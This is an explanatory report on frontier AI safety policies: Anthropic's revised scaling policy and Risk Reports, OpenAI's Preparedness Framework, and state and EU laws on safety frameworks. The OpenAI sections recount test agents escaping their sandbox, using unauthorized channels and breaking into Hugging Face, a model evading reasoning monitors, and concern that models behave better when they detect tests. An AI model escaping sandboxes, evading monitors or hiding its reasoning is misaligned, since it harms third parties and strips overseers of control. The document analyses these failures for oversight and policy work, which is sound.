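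The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even the best state-backed hackers couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that its own employees, up to the chief executive, couldn't cause one either. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep thorough logs of its AI development, test Claude's behavior systematically and get better at attacking its own safeguards. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

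The concrete plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". Karnofsky compares this with running, where someone trying to set a personal record will run faster than someone trying to set a world record. In October 2026 Anthropic completed one of the harder goals almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounties, programs that pay people for finding jailbreaks. Another goal was only to launch some security research projects. Anthropic met it within weeks and then replaced it with more detailed goals. The company sets the goals and grades itself, so an early finish could mean either that it did good work or that the goal was easy.

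Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report covers the dangers, the safeguards and any departures from earlier practice, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve it.

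About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is almost exactly the kind of audit that Michael Power described. The external reviews of Risk Reports go further, because experts with no financial interest in Anthropic see a nearly unredacted report and publish their own view of its reasoning. Anthropic must arrange such a review either if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has already invited several of these reviews.

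The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying its models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else in building a model past that threshold. In the second, all its relevant competitors can show strong safeguards, and Anthropic must match them. Both require good evidence about what competitors are doing, which a company seldom has. Neither covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Karnofsky expects little from these clauses and sees them mainly as a signal of intentions.

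### The first Risk Reports

The first report appeared with version 3.0 and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed but thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish this, mostly because of the survey. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on the public's having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

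METR (2026) had the same reservation about the separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but worried that the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Both reviews relied on evidence that existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Such evidence helps in judging the risk afterwards, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next model. When METR published its review of the first Risk Report in May, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

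The second report came out in August 2026 and was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for its best tests.

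The report also disclosed a serious mistake. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, or around 400,000 a day, while ASL-3 protections were officially in force. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote its February report, and it has since downgraded that report's verdict. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous users, but this is still a clear gap between policy and practice. The disclosure also supports the new design, since the policy requires each report to discuss such departures. A company that only had to state whether it met ASL-3 could have fixed the problem without disclosing it.

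Karnofsky writes that a Risk Report should just give the size of the risk, whereas a safety case starts from the claim that a system meets some standard. Haddon-Cave wanted something similar when he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". But much of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still reads like a safety case. The part on misalignment consists mainly of numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes a section on limitations and Claude's review of the assessment.

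In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, writes that he was wrong to be skeptical of risk reports. But he complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also finds it odd that the main threats don't include cyberattacks, and thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust should use its power to request a review.

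### Meeting the threshold

The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic observes AI progressing twice as fast as it would have without much help from AI, or expects it to. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

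This result is so close to the line that it resembles the reports of the auditors in Gujarat, who put most factories just under the legal limit for soot. But the evidence in Gujarat was hundreds of suspicious readings, and this is a single result that could fairly easily have fallen a little above or below 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized METR's later estimate as a doubling, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show which side of the line a company is on.

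METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read the evidence differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time she wrote.

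Five days after METR's review, and nine days before going public, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones could do. Under the previous policy, this would probably have meant a pause or a hurried search for a reason to avoid one, while under the new policy it meant the research, logging and testing in Anthropic's own plan.

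The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once the consequences were less drastic. But a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the warning in the prospectus whatever the safety policy required. Others found it hard to accept that Anthropic was giving this warning while raising money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that was led by their organization, the Center for AI Safety, and now has more than 1,000 signatories.

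It is not clear whether the declaration that Anthropic has met the threshold obliges it to commission an external review. Unless the trust asks for one, a review is required only for reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said the day before the announcement that it did not think its newest model had. The company says it is still working out the implications. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

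### How much outsiders can check

The terms of the external reviews have changed since the first one. Anthropic could originally veto publication of METR's work, though it didn't do so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to the same condition in October. It was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. The investigation METR published in November went much deeper. Anthropic could remove confidential information from it, but METR could say when this affected its conclusions.

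METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This may well be true, since good evidence about how AI accelerates research is useful to anyone trying to do the same. But it means that readers have to trust METR's judgment, because METR can't show them that evidence. The arrangement is still much better than QinetiQ's advice on the Nimrod, because these reviewers read the documents and said publicly that some of the evidence was weak.

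### Was the pause ever a promise?

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that rigid commitments are useful only if the people who make them can predict what will be wise later. If they guess wrong, staff waste effort on requirements that do little good, or satisfy the letter of a rule they think is foolish. He also thinks a company that paused alone would mostly help its competitors and look alarmist, because it could not yet show the public that its models were dangerous. He preferred changing the policy early and openly to abandoning it at the last moment.

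Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of this debate took place, replied that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea at the time. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast. He argues that if they had wanted only to share their current plans, they should have said so. Mowshowitz and others also saw the rewrite as a broken promise, and another critic said that people had made career decisions based on that promise.

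Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression. But he points out that METR's original proposal included an exception for reckless competitors, and says he has seen few specific examples of people who relied on the promise. He also denies that the company could revise the policy at will, saying that he started pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

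Both have a point. A policy that takes a year to change does constrain a company, and the classifiers suggest that this one did. But pausing would have been the heaviest burden, and Anthropic dropped that requirement before it had to pause. Karnofsky wrote at the time that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds for burdensome requirements within two years. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met a similar threshold. A company that removes a requirement shortly before it would apply can keep a nearly perfect record of compliance, but that record is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

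The GovAI researchers at first viewed the new version negatively but came to see it more positively. Even someone who thinks Anthropic broke its word could reasonably share their later view. People arguing about the policy have often confused three separate questions: whether Anthropic should have made the promise, whether it was wrong to withdraw it, and whether the new policy makes its models safer.

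### Thresholds and reports as permission slips

A company can easily treat a threshold as permission to release a model. If the model is below the threshold, the company can release it with the safeguards it already has and cite that finding as the reason. The heavier the penalty for crossing the threshold, the more people will want to find that the model is below it. Gujarat's pollution regulator had a related problem, because closing a factory was so drastic that the regulator rarely threatened to do it over a small violation.

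A Risk Report sets no limit that a risk must stay below, so people have less to gain by understating the risk. But no result requires the company to stop, either. Anthropic can comply by publishing a candid report that calls a risk high, explaining why the benefits are worth it, and carrying on. Reporting the risk would then serve as permission to proceed. Executives could truthfully tell a worried employee that the company had assessed the risk, disclosed it and invited outside experts to comment.

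Suppose that four of the next 20 models are dangerous, and that honest testing would identify three of them. Under a policy that requires a pause, the company finds reasons to dismiss two of those findings because a pause is so expensive, and it stops one model. Under a policy that only requires a report, the company admits all three findings, but each model is stopped only if somebody acts on the report. If the chance of that is p for each model, the reporting policy stops 3p models on average, which is more than the pause policy stops if p is above one in three and fewer if p is below it.

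Anthropic's leaders are best placed to act, but they also stand to lose by acting. The board, the trust and at least 200 employees with access to the full reports could put pressure on them, and so could governments, if they had the power and the interest. Nobody knows how large p is. Anthropic rated none of the risks in its August report above "low", so it has not yet had to decide what to do after reporting that a model is dangerous.

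## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI has a safety policy built on the same kind of if-then commitments as early versions of Anthropic's policy. The company tests each new model and rates how dangerous its abilities are, and the rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Most of those safeguards had to be ready only when OpenAI released the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems.

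### High and Critical

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in force at the time was published in April 2025. It covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

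Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen.

| Rating | Required before release | Required inside the company |
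|---|---|---|
| Below High | Testing | No special safeguards |
| High, biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls |
| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| High, self-improvement | None listed for this category | Security controls |
| Critical, any category | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard | The same safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

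OpenAI had not specified the Critical standard when it published the framework. It had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had any.

Staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. If a model scores below the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. If it scores above a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it thinks a release warrants them.

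OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that one company's strict rules protect people less once the same help is available elsewhere. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. METR's original proposal for such policies had a similar exception.

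A blog post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version's structure but criticized it for not specifying how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. In practice, safeguards count as sufficient when OpenAI's leaders accept that they are, even though a requirement to reduce the risk sufficiently rules out weak safeguards by definition.

### Before release

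For an unreleased model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, the framework required security controls, which the blog post describes as mostly general principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs. The framework required protection against the model's own misbehavior only for large-scale internal deployment, and a few days of testing may not count as that. The blog post also describes it as unclear whether this rule covered every model rated High for cybersecurity or only those able to work alone for long periods. OpenAI has since defended the narrower reading in a dispute over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. In the other two categories, a High rating required no protection against a model's misbehavior inside the company.

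The framework set rules for internal testing, but their purpose was accurate measurement. Testers were supposed to give the model the best available tools and to use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, since refusals make a model look weaker than it is. This means that OpenAI may be running a model in its most dangerous form during a test, and the thresholds did not require anyone to watch the test if the model was below Critical.

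OpenAI published a warning about a very similar danger 15 months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Next to the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that a model able to work alone for long periods might get around sandboxes (isolated computers for running a model's code) or monitoring. Such a model could then undermine the company's control over every other risk.

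### The runs nobody monitored

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that this software covered many of the company's largest training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents. It did not cover the tests in which the intrusion began. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it had not included tests of hacking ability in that work.

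OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior while investigating the incident. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have caught the problem by extending monitoring it largely already had to the runs it had left out.

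Staff had also seen several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using the same channel. The people on call decided the test did not need to stop.

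In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had found intruders. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered on July 20 that the intruders were its own agents.

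These warnings were a much better indicator of danger than an injury rate at an oil refinery, because the May event, in which agents reached the internet without permission, was nearly the same as the July one. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, investigated the incident independently and received about 1,300 records of agents' activity. But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, which excludes the team's observation in May, the decision not to stop the test in June, and most of the response in early July. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of those events.

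The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The reported change can't have caused the intrusion, because it came afterwards. It may still matter for the next incident, since one failure in July was that one group did not know what another had seen.

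### Were the models already Critical?

Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Several critics thought the July models met this definition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying it looked "awfully like" the research model was Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading. The models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said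 that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnson also noted that OpenAI could disagree by reading "all severity levels" to mean that a model must show it can exploit the most serious kinds of flaw. It was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face intrusion were serious enough. The second condition does not mention severity levels, but it requires well-protected targets, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was one.

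OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. Its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave a partial answer, saying that previous models had been assessed as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the intrusion. In September OpenAI called a different model the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the research model that rating. Neither statement explains why. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework rates models by capability, not size.

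OpenAI has not argued that each agent might have been High while the group was Critical, but this may be its strongest argument. The framework rates a single model, whereas about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, according to METR and Redwood. OpenAI wrote that sharing their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them would have been alone. Similarly, the five agents that paid a firm's suppliers each followed Meta's rule, but the team as a whole was unsafe. However, anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run 700, so a rating that covers only a single copy would be of little use in judging what the model could do in the world.

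By the time the critics spoke, OpenAI had deactivated the research model or was about to, so a Critical rating would have changed little for it. The rating would have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. It would also have meant that OpenAI had developed a Critical model without the safeguards its policy required, which gave the company a reason to prefer the narrower reading. That doesn't make the narrower reading wrong, but OpenAI alone decided which reading applied.

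### The August pause

OpenAI had already restricted one model that year, in a much smaller pause than the one that followed. On July 20, it disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model that got around its sandbox, and had restored limited access after testing new monitoring.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the intrusion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

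Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use of tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

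OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The new monitoring rule, for example, applies to models rated only High while they are still inside the company, where the old framework had required the least. So by August OpenAI no longer thought it safe to leave most internal safeguards until a model was Critical.

### How the pause ended

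The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response in August was narrower, since it continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls. But at that point it had only preliminary evidence that Astra was Critical.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it officially rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI therefore never publicly considered a model's safeguards inadequate while officially rating that model Critical.

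This timing partly reflects well on OpenAI, which started slowing down before it was certain it had to, much as Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that its model was dangerous. But OpenAI had not published a Critical standard beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards met it. OpenAI described many of the individual measures in August, but explained what they had to achieve only later, in the same post where it said they had achieved it.

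Neither the August 18 statement nor the September 1 post says what result would have kept the large run on hold. A useful criterion is one the company could fail. For example, OpenAI could have announced in early August that an outside team would make a model attempt 50 forbidden actions, and that training would resume only if the monitors caught at least 48. With a lower score, the run would stay on hold even if everyone was eager to restart it. The right threshold is hard to choose, but it is easier to choose honestly before anyone has seen the score.

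### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra had two parts, because a model this good at hacking could do harm by helping a criminal or by acting on its own. The first part concerned criminal use. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added software to catch requests the model failed to refuse, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

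On the second, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the July tests, along with a tempting opportunity to break into the systems around them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried.

That is a large improvement, but the post doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the Nimrod fleet. At that rate, about 21 of 700 agents would try to break in, and in July a few agents could show the others how. A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested, as METR worried Claude Opus 4.6 might.

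OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI had seen such evasion mostly in tests that asked for it, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall. But monitoring was the safeguard that OpenAI thought would have caught the July intrusion, and it works less well on Astra, which replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting misbehavior as it happens.

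In mid-November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under its framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards from one release to the next and expects most releases to need few new ones. It therefore probably reused much of its case for releasing the first Astra to justify releasing the second.

### After Astra

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not publicly known to have published a new version of the framework, although it had expected to do so before any model became Critical. It has published shorter statements instead. In September, it disclosed six more safety incidents and began using a new internal process for reporting them, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers safeguards from training through release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security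 incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, is the most ambitious of these statements. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this to grow into full safety cases, like those in aviation, but calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for the practice.

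This would put the written argument before training instead of before release, which is where it belongs after what happened in July. But the Nimrod also had a safety case, written by people who were already sure the aircraft was safe. A team with an expensive training run on hold will want to conclude that the run can continue. OpenAI would need to give time and authority to someone who doesn't want it to continue, so that they can look for what the team missed.

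In October, OpenAI promised to propose ways for companies and governments to slow AI development together when safety falls behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* leaves those proposals to a later document. They could make it easier to end a pause for the right reasons, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors every week.

### Did anyone rely on the framework?

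OpenAI staff may have treated the framework as permission for internal work. OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical, so staff could test it with reduced safeguards and did not have to justify leaving the tests unmonitored. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had also cited the framework's wording to argue that it did not need extra safeguards. But it was responding to critics after the fact, so the argument doesn't show how OpenAI made the original decision.

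Alternatively, the framework may have had a gap that nobody relied on. OpenAI attributes the missing monitoring to its judgment about which work was riskiest, and doesn't mention the ratings. The company also monitored many training runs and most of its coding agents, although the framework did not clearly require this, so it was doing more than the minimum. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 may not have thought about the framework.

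The framework may also have applied, and OpenAI may have broken it. If days of work by hundreds of agents counts as large-scale internal deployment, a model rated High for cybersecurity should have had safeguards against misalignment. Failing to provide them would be ordinary policy-practice decoupling, a gap in OpenAI's compliance rather than in its rules.

The public evidence favors the gap, but not strongly. Nobody has produced a case of an OpenAI employee citing a model's rating as the reason to leave a test unmonitored. At Texas City, by contrast, a colleague of the executives said the injury rate was why they didn't intervene. But a policy can influence people who never cite it. For more than a year, OpenAI's main document on severe risks had tied most safeguards to release. Staff used to this might come to think of unreleased models as safe and put less effort into protecting the tests,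 without ever asking what the framework allowed.

OpenAI's internal records could probably settle much of this. The framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be notes on how the group rated these models and what it thought the ratings implied. The record of the June 27 alert may show why staff let the test continue. If they wrote that the model was only High, they treated the rating as permission to continue. They misjudged the problem if they wrote that it was under control, and a stricter framework might not have helped in that case.

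It would be even more useful to know whether anyone asked before July for the tests to be monitored. If a manager refused because the framework didn't require monitoring, the manager was treating the minimum as enough. If the reason was the computing cost, the refusal was a response to cost pressure. If nobody asked, the gap is the better explanation.

Once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it quickly began monitoring all of the model's tool use, which is weak evidence that ratings affect what staff do. But this was less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the company might have done the same whatever Astra's rating. It would be better evidence that people relied on the ratings if, before July, monitoring of internal tests usually increased when a model's rating went up but not when staff became worried for other reasons.

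Outsiders may eventually see some of these records. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

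## Laws that require AI companies to publish safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies voluntarily, and either could have broken its policy without risking a fine. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Companies still write their own frameworks, so they largely decide what they must obey.

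### From a pledge to a law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. Four more joined later. Each company promised to name the level at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Companies that signed but published nothing faced no penalty.

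Governments have since added penalties and, in some places, outside checks.

| Rules | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Each company, to criteria that experts drafted | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
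| California, SB 53 (in force 2026) | Each company, on ten set subjects | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Each company | The attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Each company | The attorney general, plus an auditor the company hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
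| White House accord (2026) | Each company | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |

California's strictest requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe their approach to ten subjects, including how they set capability thresholds, protect their models from theft and handle the risks of using them internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or define how much testing is enough. Developers must describe their policy on using outside testers, for example, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they aren't required to hire any.

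California's legislature knew that SB 53 set a minimum. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the aim was transparency, and "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations. Illinois added a yearly third-party audit. Campaigners had tried and failed to get one into both earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

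The EU's AI Act goes further. It puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. They are also generally expected to have independent outsiders test the riskiest models, unless they look for qualified testers and can't find any. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model or fine it up to 3% of its annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

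The American federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

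The accord originally had no dates. In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first compliance review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

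### What California's law did not require of OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. One of the ten subjects the law covers is the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. So the legislature had identified almost exactly what went wrong. But the law only required OpenAI to describe how it managed this risk and to follow that description, not to monitor its internal tests.

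It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to the state. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mostly in terms of death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents used unauthorized channels, and the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deception, so this provision might apply.

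Older laws, which don't depend on what a company chose to put in its framework, may turn out to matter more. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law.

### The cost of a precise promise

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. If a developer promises to run ten specific safety tests before each release and runs only nine, the state can fine it. A developer that promises "appropriate testing" and runs four tests has probably complied, even though it tested less.

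A company's lawyers will notice while drafting the framework that every number, deadline or "always" is a commitment the company can later break, while phrases such as "where appropriate" leave the decision with the company. SB 53 adds to the pressure to write vaguely. It excuses a false statement about safety if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. An honest slip is still a violation, though the fine can be lower because the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

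The fine alone is too small to explain much caution, unless a court counts many violations. The law sets the fine "per violation" but doesn't define how to count them. If each of 100 unmonitored tests were a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $100 million. A publicly traded company also has to worry about investors suing over a broken promise, and any company would want to avoid the bad publicity.

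Companies also face pressure to publish more specific and demanding frameworks. Customers, employees and journalists can see when a framework is vague, and some will say so. A company that wants to be known for safety has a reason to promise more than its rivals. Anthropic did this in its early policy, before any law required one, though it later withdrew its most demanding promise.

The incentive to write vaguely is also much weaker when someone other than the company decides what the framework must contain. If a regulator requires all ten tests, a company gains nothing by writing "appropriate testing". The EU's Code sets some of the content through its criteria for frameworks, while the American state laws mostly list the subjects a framework must cover.

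### Separate documents for the law

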